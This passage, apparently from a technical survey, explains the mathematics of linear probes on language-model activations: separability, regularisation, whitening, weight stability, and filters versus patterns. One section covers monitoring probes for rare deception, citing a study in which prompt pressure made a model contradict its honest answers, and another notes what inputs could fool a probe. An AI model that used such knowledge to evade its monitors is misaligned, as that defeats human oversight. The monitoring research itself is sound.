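The training examples usually do not determine a single boundary. Activations have thousands of dimensions, while many labelled datasets hold only hundreds or a few thousand texts, so many hyperplanes classify every training example correctly. Which boundary training picks depends on the loss, the regularization penalty and the preprocessing, and different choices can lead to quite different boundaries.

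### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take n points in D dimensions and consider only hyperplanes through the origin. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points yes or no. The number of these that some hyperplane can separate is

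C(n, D) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose D−1)]

The proof adds one point at a time. A labelling of the old points that a hyperplane can separate stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(n, D−1) labellings. Hence C(n+1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

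A probe's bias b lets its boundary lie away from the origin. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 has the same effect, so D = d + 1 for a probe on d-dimensional activations. With d = 2, a line can produce all 8 labellings of three points that are not on one line. For four points, no three of them on one line, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

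With d = 4,096, D is 4,097. A probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 activations, and exactly half of the labellings of 8,194. Around that point the fraction it can fit drops sharply, from about 98.5% at 8,000 activations to about 1.2% at 8,400, by Orhan's approximation.

The proof also shows that a perfect fit to the training examples often leaves the label of a new example undetermined. With n = 8,194 and random labels that a hyperplane can separate, there is a 98% chance that some separating hyperplane passes through a given new point, so the point could fall on either side. At 12,291 points the chance is still about half. Real concepts are more regular than random labels, so a probe for sentiment or truth does far better on new texts than these figures suggest, though the training examples alone do not explain why.

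Cover's result assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any D or fewer of them are linearly independent. Real activations have more structure than that, and Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) note in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that the theorem has proved hard to extend. The count also treats all dimensions alike, so a direction in which activations vary by a thousandth of a unit adds as much to it as one in which they vary by ten. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the 8,192-dimensional activations had an effective dimensionality below 100. The other directions can still help to separate arbitrary labels, but only with very large weights.

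Perfect separation is also common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on 28 layers for each of six datasets, including film reviews, sarcastic headlines and hate speech. The classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases, though the exact count is uncertain because some fits gave convergence warnings.

### Logistic regression on separable data

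If a boundary classifies every training example correctly, scaling up w and b always lowers the cross-entropy. Without a penalty on their size, the weights therefore grow without limit and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, no matter how often the probe is wrong on new texts.

Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that under gradient descent the direction of w tends to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest training examples. Rosset and colleagues had shown in 2003 that the direction of a ridge-penalised probe tends to the same limit as the penalty shrinks to zero. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) builds on both results.

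Once the weights are large, an example with a logit of m towards its correct label has a loss of about e^(−m). If the nearest example has m = 10 and another has m = 20, the nearest contributes about 22,000 times as much. Training therefore lowers the total loss mainly by raising the smallest m. For a given length of w, the smallest m is largest when the boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

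Four examples in two dimensions illustrate this. The positives are (1, 0) and (1, 6), and the negatives are (−1, 0) and (−1, −6). The maximum-margin boundary is the vertical line h₁ = 0, which is 1 unit from every example. The table gives the ridge-penalised solution for several penalty strengths α. By symmetry, b = 0 in every row.

| Penalty α | Weight vector | Angle from the maximum-margin direction | Distance to nearest example |
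|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.022, 0.061) | 70° | 0.35 |
| 1 | (0.16, 0.25) | 58° | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | (2.32, 0.55) | 13° | 0.97 |
| 0.0001 | (6.04, 0.66) | 6° | 0.99 |

The probe in every row classifies all four examples correctly, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them, even though the first and last weight vectors are more than 60 degrees apart.

Under a very strong ridge penalty, the direction of w tends towards the difference of means, which is (2, 6) here and lies 72° from the maximum-margin direction. The penalty keeps w close to zero, so every probability is close to 0.5. Every example then has an error of about the same size and influences the weights equally. Under a weak penalty, only the examples nearest the boundary still have sizeable errors, so the direction depends mainly on those few.

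The boundary approaches the limit slowly. Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.0001 only reduced the angle from 13° to 6°. Gradient descent without a penalty also slows down, because the errors that drive it shrink as the weights grow. If a researcher stops it after a fixed number of steps, the boundary also depends on that number.

### Directions of large variance

The margin is a distance in activation space, so it depends on the scale of each direction. Holstege and colleagues make this exact by rewriting the problem in whitened coordinates. Whitening rotates the activations into uncorrelated directions and divides each one by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1. Let λ_k be the original variance along direction k (an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix) and let v_k be the probe's weight on whitened coordinate k. The squared length of the original weight vector is then

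‖w‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

The maximum-margin boundary minimises the sum of squared whitened weights, each divided by the variance λ along its direction, while keeping every example's logit at least 1 in magnitude with the correct sign. A whitened weight of 1 adds 0.04 to this sum if λ = 25, 1 if λ = 1, and 100 if λ = 0.01. An ordinary ridge penalty of any strength uses the same sum, so it also penalises weights less along high-variance directions.

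When two features both predict the label in training, a probe trained this way tends to put most of its weight on the one with larger variance, even if the other tracks the concept better. The probe may therefore rely on a confound, such as topic or writing style, that changes the activations much more than the concept does.

Standardising each coordinate, a common step in probing, removes only part of the effect because it leaves the correlations between coordinates. Suppose two standardised coordinates have a correlation of 0.9. The variance is 1.9 along their sum and 0.1 along their difference, so the L2 penalty for the same spread in the probe's output is still 19 times as large along the difference.

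After whitening, the penalty is the sum of the v_k², which treats all directions alike. Up to a constant, it also equals the average squared logit over the training examples, so it discourages needlessly large logits. In the four-point case, whitening makes the two kinds of example symmetrical, and the probe picks the vertical line at every value of α.

### When whitening helps and when it fails

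Holstege and colleagues tested whitening in a simulation with 1,000 training examples and a misleading feature. A "core" coordinate equalled the label, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A "spurious" coordinate was five times as large and matched the label for 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The other coordinates, up to about 2,000, were pure noise.

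An ordinary probe goes wrong here because relying partly on the spurious feature lowers its penalty. Using only the core coordinate takes a weight of 1, for a penalty of 1. If the probe instead gets half of each logit from the core coordinate and half from the spurious one, those weights add 0.25 and 0.01 to the penalty. The 100 or so exceptions then have logits near 0, and the probe can raise each of them to 1 through that example's particular pattern of noise, which adds about 0.0025 per exception. The total is about 0.51, roughly half the penalty for using the core coordinate alone. But new examples have different noise, so when the spurious feature contradicts a new example's label, the logit is close to 0 and the probe's accuracy is close to chance.

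Whitening gave almost perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still clearly beat the ordinary probe when there were more. Holstege and colleagues also derived the large-sample limit of the whitened weights when noise coordinates outnumber examples. In that limit, with the simulation's settings, the core coordinate contributes about 0.97 to the logit and the spurious one about 0.02.

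Whitening breaks down when the number of dimensions is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training sample, and dividing by their tiny standard deviations greatly inflates them. In the same large-sample formula, noise shifts a new example's logit by about 0.1 (one standard deviation) when there are twice as many noise coordinates as examples. When there are only 1% more, the shift is about 1, as large as the signal. The paper's remedy is a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix, which adjusts the eigenvalues before the division. Whitening 4,096-dimensional activations from about 4,000 texts requires a similar correction.

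The tests on real data used three standard benchmarks, each with a known misleading feature. The main measure is accuracy on the worst-scoring group of examples, usually one where the feature contradicts the label. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the background usually matches the bird (only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land). In CelebA, blond hair correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, the label is how two sentences relate, and negation words correlate with contradiction.

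On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 over standardisation. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest this is because negation words may not be a large-variance feature and may be partly useful for the task. Adding whitening to three existing methods for resisting misleading features improved two of them on Waterbirds and otherwise mostly changed little.

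The Waterbirds figures imply that standardising was about 10 points worse than doing nothing. Yet standardising did somewhat reduce the probe's use of large-variance directions, so variance cannot be the whole explanation. These experiments used image networks and BERT, each fine-tuned for the task, and read only the final layer, so they do not show whether whitening helps as much in the middle layers of a large language model. When the concept lies in a large-variance direction, whitening removes a helpful preference for such directions.

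### Choosing the strength of the ridge penalty

Most probing studies do not whiten, which leaves the ridge penalty as the main control over the boundary. *RAPTOR* studies how much the strength of that penalty matters. Gao and colleagues trained probes at every layer of six instruction-tuned models, from Qwen-3B to Llama-3.1-70B, on the six datasets above. For each combination they tried 100 penalty strengths spanning six orders of magnitude, kept the one with the best validation accuracy, and refitted the probe.

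Tuning the penalty raised accuracy by 3.5 points averaged over layers, and by 3.1 points at the best layer, compared with logistic regression under a fixed penalty (α proportional to one over the number of training examples). The gain was sometimes much larger. On hate speech in Llama-3.1-8B, the layer average rose from 67.6% to 75.0%.

To measure how stable the direction was, they refitted each probe 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training data, and averaged the cosine similarity between the resulting weight vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median was 0.90 for the tuned probes and 0.81 for those with a fixed penalty. The tuned probes were more stable in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, even though they were tuned only for accuracy.

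The difference of means was even more stable, but classifying by the nearer class mean was 7.2 points less accurate than the tuned probe, averaged over layers. A strong enough penalty turns the probe's direction into the difference of means, so raising α makes the direction more stable but, past some point, makes the classifier less accurate.

Gao and colleagues explain the link between penalty and stability with an idealised model, in which activations vary equally in all directions and one true direction determines the odds of the label. The fitted weight vector has a part of length a along the true direction and a stray part of length s perpendicular to it. Two probes trained on separate samples share the first part but have unrelated stray parts, so

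cosine similarity between the two probes ≈ a²/(a² + s²)

If a = 2 and s = 1, the two probes have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other and about 0.89 with the true direction. In this idealised model, accuracy also depends on the fit only through the ratio a/s, so the penalty that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one. The trade-off between accuracy and stability in real models must come from something the idealised model leaves out. The most obvious candidate is that real activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

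The model also predicts that accuracy depends on the number of examples per dimension, much as in Cover's count. Gao and colleagues checked this by subsampling real activations in 12 settings. Predicted and observed accuracy rose together as the samples grew, with a median rank correlation of 0.86.

### Penalties that select a few dimensions

An L1 penalty replaces the sum of squared weights with the sum of their absolute values. It sets most weights to exactly zero, so it appeals to researchers who want to name the few neurons responsible for a behaviour. But when dimensions are correlated, which of them keep nonzero weights is close to arbitrary.

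Suppose two coordinates are identical copies and a probe needs a combined weight of 1 on them. The ridge penalty is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so ridge splits the weight evenly. The L1 penalty is 1 for both, and for (0.3, 0.7) too. If the coordinates are only nearly identical, small chance differences in the training sample determine which one keeps a nonzero weight under L1.

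Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in practice in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated earlier work that used L1-penalised logistic regression to find "hallucination neurons", a small set of feedforward neurons whose activity predicts false answers. Their probes covered all 348,160 feedforward neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. They labelled a question faithful if all ten sampled answers were correct and hallucinated if all ten were wrong, and dropped the other questions.

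The probes predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.81 on general trivia, using nine neurons, and 0.97 on biomedical questions, using eight, but which neurons they selected depended on the training sample and the penalty. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. When they refitted the probes on resampled training data, the average overlap between the selected sets (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was between 0.45 and 0.69, depending on the dataset. For two sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means about six neurons in common. When they refitted with a ridge penalty and ranked neurons by the size of their weights, the top of the ranking contained between 0 and 25% of the neurons that the L1 probe had selected.

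L1 penalties have another drawback on the residual stream, which one could rotate without changing the model's behaviour. A ridge probe on raw activations makes the same predictions after such a rotation, but an L1 probe generally does not, because its penalty depends on the choice of axes. A ridge probe that standardises each coordinate first has the same drawback.

### How much the direction varies

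Logistic regression with a ridge penalty has a single best solution, so when the fit fully converges, the random seed affects the probe only through the choice of training texts. The published figures on variation between probes mostly reflect differences between training samples, and they depend heavily on how much those samples overlap.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each of 150 probes five times, once per cross-validation fold, so any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions. The median cosine similarity between a probe's two least similar weight vectors was 0.82 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For difference-of-means directions, it was 0.99 on both models.

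Probes trained on entirely different texts can differ much more. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) fitted ten logistic regression probes, each on a different 500 comments from the same dataset, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25. This is well above chance, since two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. But if the formula in *RAPTOR* holds here, each probe is about 60° from the direction the ten share.

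The toxicity paper concludes that the ten probes learned substantially different decision boundaries, but the cosine similarities between their weight vectors don't establish this. Cosine similarity gives all directions equal weight, including those in which activations hardly vary. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, and two probes have the weight vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine similarity is −0.8, but their logits have a correlation of 0.998 across texts because the first axis causes almost all of the variation in both.

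The correlation between two probes' logits is a kind of cosine similarity that weights each direction by its variance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compared this measure with ordinary cosine similarity for truth probes trained on different kinds of statement. The weighted version, computed with the covariance of the test data, explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind ranked statements of another, while the ordinary version explained 56%.

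So a low cosine similarity between two weight vectors is weak evidence that they classify ordinary texts differently. It is a bigger problem for a researcher who wants to interpret the weight vector or add it to the activations to steer the model, because a direction that barely affects the logits can still make up much of w. The difference can also matter for unusual texts. If an input moves the activations along the second axis, which hardly varied in training, the logits of the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) will shift in opposite directions.

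### Training on a handful of positive examples

All this suggests that a probe needs many examples, which would make rare behaviour hard to detect. A model that deceives its users once in a hundred thousand conversations might supply only a few confirmed cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether many negative examples can make up for having few positive ones.

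The experiments used two tasks, spam detection with Gemma-2-9b and honesty detection with Llama-3.3-70B. In the honesty task, pressure in the prompt led the model to contradict the answers it had given when asked neutrally. The probes were trained on 1 to 150 positives, with either the same number of negatives or all the available ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The loss for the linear probes gave both classes equal total weight. The test sets were balanced, and each result was an average over ten random splits.

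With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, averaged over the five best types of probe. Recall at a 1% false positive rate, the share of positives a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives, rose by 0.093 on spam and 0.034 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the positives with these messages helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to fit the style of the generated messages.

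The spam probes partly answer the worry about small samples. Gemma-2-9b has 3,584-dimensional activations, so a hyperplane could fit practically any labelling of fewer than 2,000 examples. The probes were useful anyway, presumably because the ridge penalty favours high-variance directions and spam shows up in them. This is less likely to happen with a subtle concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim call spam a relatively simple concept for modern models. When they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples no longer clearly helped. With 1 to 10 positive examples, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031.

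The study also measured how well probes rank examples, which doesn't show where the trained boundary lies. AUROC ignores the bias b, and recall at a 1% false positive rate uses a threshold chosen from the test negatives instead of the trained boundary. A few positives can be enough for a stable ranking and still leave the boundary very uncertain.

Suppose that along the probe's direction negatives have a mean score of 0 and positives a mean of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is above 0.9999. With 1,750 training negatives, the highest will score about 3.4. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between that score and the lowest positive's. With three training positives, the lowest might score 4.4 in one sample and 5.9 in another, which puts the boundary at 3.9 or 4.65. The probe then misses about 2% of new positives in the first case and 9% in the second, although it ranks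 examples identically in both. A researcher with many negatives and few positives would do better to ignore the fitted b and set the threshold from held-out negatives, at whatever false positive rate is tolerable. The share of positives that this threshold catches remains uncertain, and measuring it requires more positives.

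## What the weight vector shows

A probe's weight vector has one entry for each dimension of the activation, but large weights don't reliably mark the dimensions that carry the concept. Brain researchers ran into this problem years ago, because they train the same kind of linear classifier on signals from electrodes and scanners to learn which part of the brain is involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to operate. Even if the classifier is very accurate, the surgeon could cut in the wrong places and miss the right ones.

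### Filters and patterns

A probe's weight vector w is a filter, a direction whose dot product with an activation gives a score for a concept. A pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The filter and the pattern need not point the same way, because a good filter has to respond to the concept and also ignore everything else that varies.

The smallest example has two coordinates. Let c be 1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it, and let n be noise, meaning anything else that varies between texts:

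h₁ = c + n
h₂ = n

Subtracting gives h₁ − h₂ = c, so the filter (1, −1) recovers the concept perfectly. The pattern is (1, 0), because changing c moves h₁ and leaves h₂ alone. The angle between filter and pattern is 45°, a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. h₂ contains no information about the concept, but someone who took the weights to show where the concept is encoded would conclude that h₂ carries it as strongly as h₁, with the opposite sign.

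The noise in real activations never cancels exactly. Suppose n has variance 4 and each coordinate also has its own noise with variance 0.1. The best filter is then about (1, −0.98), and its cosine similarity with the pattern is 0.72. If all the noise is normally distributed, this filter classifies 99% of texts correctly, compared with 69% for h₁ alone and 50% for h₂ alone. The large weight on h₂ is therefore not a fitting error.

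Weights can also mislead in other ways. The middle row of this table is an example from Haufe and colleagues, and m is a second noise source, independent of n.

| Activation | Pattern | Best filter | What the weights get wrong as a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c + n, n) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | h₂ has a full weight but does not carry the concept |
| Class means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), noise variances 1.02 and 0.15, noise covariance −0.30 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | h₂ has twice the weight of h₁ but does not carry the concept |
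| (c + n, c + n + m) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | h₂ has no weight but carries the concept as strongly as h₁ |

In the bottom row, h₂ is a noisier copy of h₁, so it does not help a probe. In the middle row, the label's correlation is 0.83 with h₁, 0.04 with h₂ and 0.92 with the filter's score. According to Haufe and colleagues, nonzero weights on both coordinates show only that the concept is in at least one of them.

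### From filter to pattern

The general case needs one assumption about the noise. Suppose activations with the concept follow a normal distribution around the mean μ₊, activations without it follow one around μ₋, and both have the same covariance matrix Σ. Write Δ = μ₊ − μ₋ for the difference of means. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an activation h has the concept are

−½(h − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₊) + ½(h − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₋) + constant

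Multiplying out the brackets gives the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. What remains is linear in h:

log odds = (Σ⁻¹Δ)·h + constant

The logit of a logistic regression probe is its estimate of these log odds, so with enough data and no penalty, training gives w = Σ⁻¹Δ. The factor Σ⁻¹ shrinks the weight along directions where activations vary a lot within each class and enlarges it along directions where they vary little. This is why w tilts from (1, 0) towards (1, −1) in the small example.

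Multiplying by the covariance matrix of all the activations, Cov(h), undoes the tilt. If a share π of the texts has the concept, Cov(h) = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, and therefore

Cov(h)w = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ] Δ

The bracket is a positive number, so the result points along the difference of means. In the small example with a noise variance of 4, Cov(h) has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0).

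Haufe and colleagues prove a more general version that does not depend on normal distributions. Take any linear score z = w·h, with h and z measured from their averages, and split each activation into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, h = az + remainder. If the remainder is uncorrelated with z, then Cov(h, z) = a Var(z). Since Cov(h, z) = Cov(h)w, only one vector a is possible:

a = Cov(h)w / Var(z)

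Each entry of a is the slope from regressing one coordinate on the probe's logit, so it estimates how much that coordinate changes when the logit rises by 1. This pattern can be computed from the probe and a sample of ordinary activations, without labels or the original training data. The calculation also involves no division by tiny variances, so sampling noise affects a less than it affects w.

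The filter and the pattern always make an angle of less than 90°, because w·Cov(h)w is the variance of the logit, which is positive. They coincide if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated but their variances differ, the nonzero weights are in the right places but have the wrong relative sizes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls coordinates such as h₂ suppressor variables and notes that, for linear discriminant analysis, the multiplication removes them completely. (Linear discriminant analysis is the classifier that computes Σ⁻¹Δ directly from the class means and covariance.)

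A badly fitted probe can produce a misleading pattern. If the probe in the small example had the weights (1, 0), multiplying them by Cov(h) would give (5, 4), which suggests that the concept moves h₂ almost as much as h₁. This happens because the logit still contains noise that also moves h₂. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking accuracy on new data before interpreting a pattern, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial for brain researchers, gives the same advice.

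### How far weights stray in a simulation

Haufe and colleagues measured the problem by simulating recordings from 64 sensors in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal of interest made up 10% of the mixture, a distractor that overlapped with it in one corner made up 60%, and random noise made up the rest. They fitted logistic regression to 100 such datasets of 1,000 measurements each and correlated the weights with the signal's known true pattern.

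| Logistic regression | Weights vs true pattern | Converted weights vs true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The ridge penalty helped, as expected, since a very strong one turns w into the difference of means. But the weights still could not be reliably interpreted. All the probes gave large weights to a corner of the grid where only the distractor was active, and these weights were so stable across the 100 datasets that they would have passed a significance test. Finding the same large weights in fresh data is therefore no evidence that those dimensions carry the concept.

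A probe trained with an L1 penalty can have few nonzero weights even when many dimensions carry the concept, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that affects many channels. The "hallucination neurons" that L1 probes select in language models may therefore not be the only neurons that carry information about hallucination, and the selection is also unstable.

The covariance between each sensor and the label, which is proportional to the difference of means, recovered the true pattern about as well as the converted weights did. A researcher who has labels and only wants the pattern therefore doesn't need to train a probe.

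### Concepts that overlap

In a transformer, the "noise" that a filter has to cancel is often another concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how the LLaMA-2 models represent simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They point out that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when the data contain no confound, if another feature varies among the statements along a direction that is not perpendicular to truth.

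Suppose truth moves the activation along (1, 0) and another feature, f, which is unrelated to truth in the data, moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The score of a probe with weights (1, 0) would rise by 0.6 for each unit of f. Training instead turns the weight vector w to (1, −0.75), where f no longer affects the score, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The cosine similarity between w and the truth direction is then 0.8, an angle of 37°. The difference of means points exactly along (1, 0), because f has the same average among true and false statements.

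Language models may often represent concepts along directions that aren't perpendicular. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another. Marks and Tegmark cite the hypothesis, called superposition, that networks do represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

"The Geometry of Truth" proposes using the difference of means itself as the weight vector, which it calls a mass-mean probe. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, the probe multiplies the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, which gives the filter derived above. On other datasets it omits this correction, because the covariance there may differ. A filter that cancels the interference in its training data can amplify different interference. In the small example, suppose the noise in h₂ changes sign in the new texts, so that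 h₂ = −n. The filter (1, −1) now gives c + 2n, and its accuracy with a noise variance of 4 falls from 100% to 60%, while h₁ alone still gets 69%. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, the mass-mean probes were about as accurate on new datasets as logistic regression, but in the smallest they were less accurate.

### The causal inner product

The angle between two concepts depends on the coordinates used to measure it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) start from the model's final step, which scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation h with the token's vector γ, a row of the unembedding matrix. Stretching or skewing the space of activations and applying the inverse change to the token vectors would leave the predictions exactly the same but change the angles between activations. The predictions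 therefore give no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for comparing concept directions.

They choose an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary freely of each other. The gender of a word and its language are an example, since "king" can become "queen" or "roi" independently. Under some assumptions, including that such concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, one such inner product is

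⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary. This is the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2-7B, most pairs of concepts that can vary freely came out close to perpendicular under it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" relates filters to patterns. The log odds of "queen" over "king" as the next token are h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), where h is the final hidden state and γ gives each token's unembedding vector. The difference between the two token vectors is therefore a gender filter that the model already contains. The corresponding pattern is a vector that, when added to h, changes the gender of the next word without changing its language, so it has to raise the gender filter's score and leave the language filter's score unchanged. The paper shows that multiplying the gender filter by Cov(γ)⁻¹,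 the inverse covariance of the token vectors, gives such a pattern.

To illustrate this with the numbers from the truth example, let the gender filter be (1, −0.75) and the language filter (0, 1.25), whose ordinary cosine similarity is −0.6. If token vectors vary independently along the two filters with a variance of 1, Cov(γ) has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying its inverse by the gender filter gives (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the language score unchanged. Adding the gender filter itself would raise the gender score by 1.56 and lower the language score by 0.94.

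Haufe and colleagues multiply the filter by the covariance of the activations, while Park and colleagues multiply it by the inverse covariance of the token vectors. The two methods give the same direction when these matrices are proportional, as they are in this example if the two concepts also vary independently and with equal variance among the activations. This isn't guaranteed in a real model. Multiplying by the activation covariance works for any probe at any layer, but it only describes how activations vary together across texts. Park and colleagues' method, the causal inner product, concerns how changing the activation would affect the output, but it applies at the final layer, where the token vectors act.

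### Measurements on language models

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports how much filters and patterns differ in practice. The researchers had a model reason through a question step by step, then copied single activations from that reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer directly. They trained probes to predict whether the copied activation would make the direct answer correct. The 150 probes covered 25 tasks, three layers and two models. At the layers the paper focuses on, their average AUROC was 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

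The probes used standardised activations, so the researchers divided each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate to get the weight vector for the raw activations. This put the vectors they compared in the same coordinate system. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 on Llama (about 73°) and 0.23 on Qwen (about 77°). The pattern and the difference of means had almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 on both models.

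At a cosine similarity of 0.30, only 9% of the weight vector's squared length lies along the pattern, and at 0.23 only 5% does. The rest is a mixture of useful cancellation and chance features of the training sample. The weight vectors varied more between training folds than the patterns did, but the folds overlapped too much to estimate the size of each part. If everything off the pattern were due to chance, two Llama probes trained on no shared questions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Whatever the mixture, the weight vector was a poor guide to how the activations differed between the two classes, and the researchers built their interventions from class means instead.

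### Translating weights into words

Another way to interpret a weight vector is the logit lens, which multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a final activation, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. If a sentiment probe's highest-scoring tokens included "wonderful" and "delightful" and its lowest included "awful", that would be some evidence about what the probe had learned.

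Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, applied the vocabulary test to linear probes for whether a step in a mathematical argument is important, with a separate weight vector for each layer. They counted a step as important if the model needed it to reach the right answer. Their main probe was a small neural network that reads all layers at once, and it was at least 80% accurate across five reasoning models.

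The highest-scoring tokens made no sense for any model, dataset or layer. At one layer they included "accommodating" and "imaginative", and at a later one they were mostly fragments of numbers, such as "037" and "770". Nikankin and colleagues report this as a null result and suggest that the probes do not rely on directions that correspond to readable words.

That may be right, since there is no obvious word for "this step matters". But the logit lens is a doubtful tool for a weight vector, because it is meant for activations, and a weight vector is a filter. In the small example, suppose token A has the vector (1, 0) and token B has (0, −1). The filter (1, −1) gives both tokens a score of 1, even though B's score on a real activation is −n, which has nothing to do with the concept. The pattern (1, 0) gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

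Applying the logit lens to a pattern gives a token with unembedding vector γ the score γ·Cov(h)w. This is the covariance, across texts, between the token's logit-lens score and the probe's logit, ignoring the normalisation before the model's last step. The top-ranked tokens are those whose scores tend to rise with the probe's. Nikankin and colleagues applied the lens to the weight vectors, so their null result does not show whether the patterns would have been readable. Even a pattern may give nonsense in early and middle layers, where activations need not be in a form that the unembedding matrix can use.

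### What the weights are still good for

The weight vector w determines exactly how the probe responds to a change in the activation. If the activation changes by a vector v, the logit changes by w·v, whatever caused the change. The weight vector is therefore the right thing to examine when a probe gives a false alarm, or when one wants to know what could fool it. In the small example, a text that raises h₂ by 2 for an unrelated reason lowers the logit by 2, which the pattern (1, 0) does not show.

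*Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) objects to converting the weights by multiplying them by the covariance. A classifier may give a very high weight to the feature that best separates the classes, and the conversion spreads that weight over every feature correlated with it. This objection is correct if the aim is to learn which inputs the classifier relies on, but it does not help someone who wants to know where the concept is. The paper also grants that the converted weights would reveal when a heavily weighted feature is zero in every example except one outlier, which the original weights do not show.

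The weight vector and the pattern vector are more informative together than either is alone. If a dimension has a large weight but almost no pattern, the probe uses it to cancel interference. A dimension with a strong pattern and almost no weight carries the concept but adds little to what other dimensions already provide.

### Choosing a direction

The filter is better for detecting a concept in texts like the training texts, since it has lower error by construction. The pattern is better for most other purposes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues for using the pattern to train a model not to rely on a concept and to remove a concept from a layer.

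A model that screens résumés, for example, should not base its score on the applicant's gender. If gender changes by δ, the activation moves by δ times the pattern a, and a linear score u·h changes by δ(u·a). Gender therefore has no effect on the score exactly when u is perpendicular to the pattern. Being perpendicular to the filter is not enough. In the small example, u = (1, 1) is perpendicular to the filter (1, −1), but its score is c + 2n, which still changes one-for-one with the concept c.

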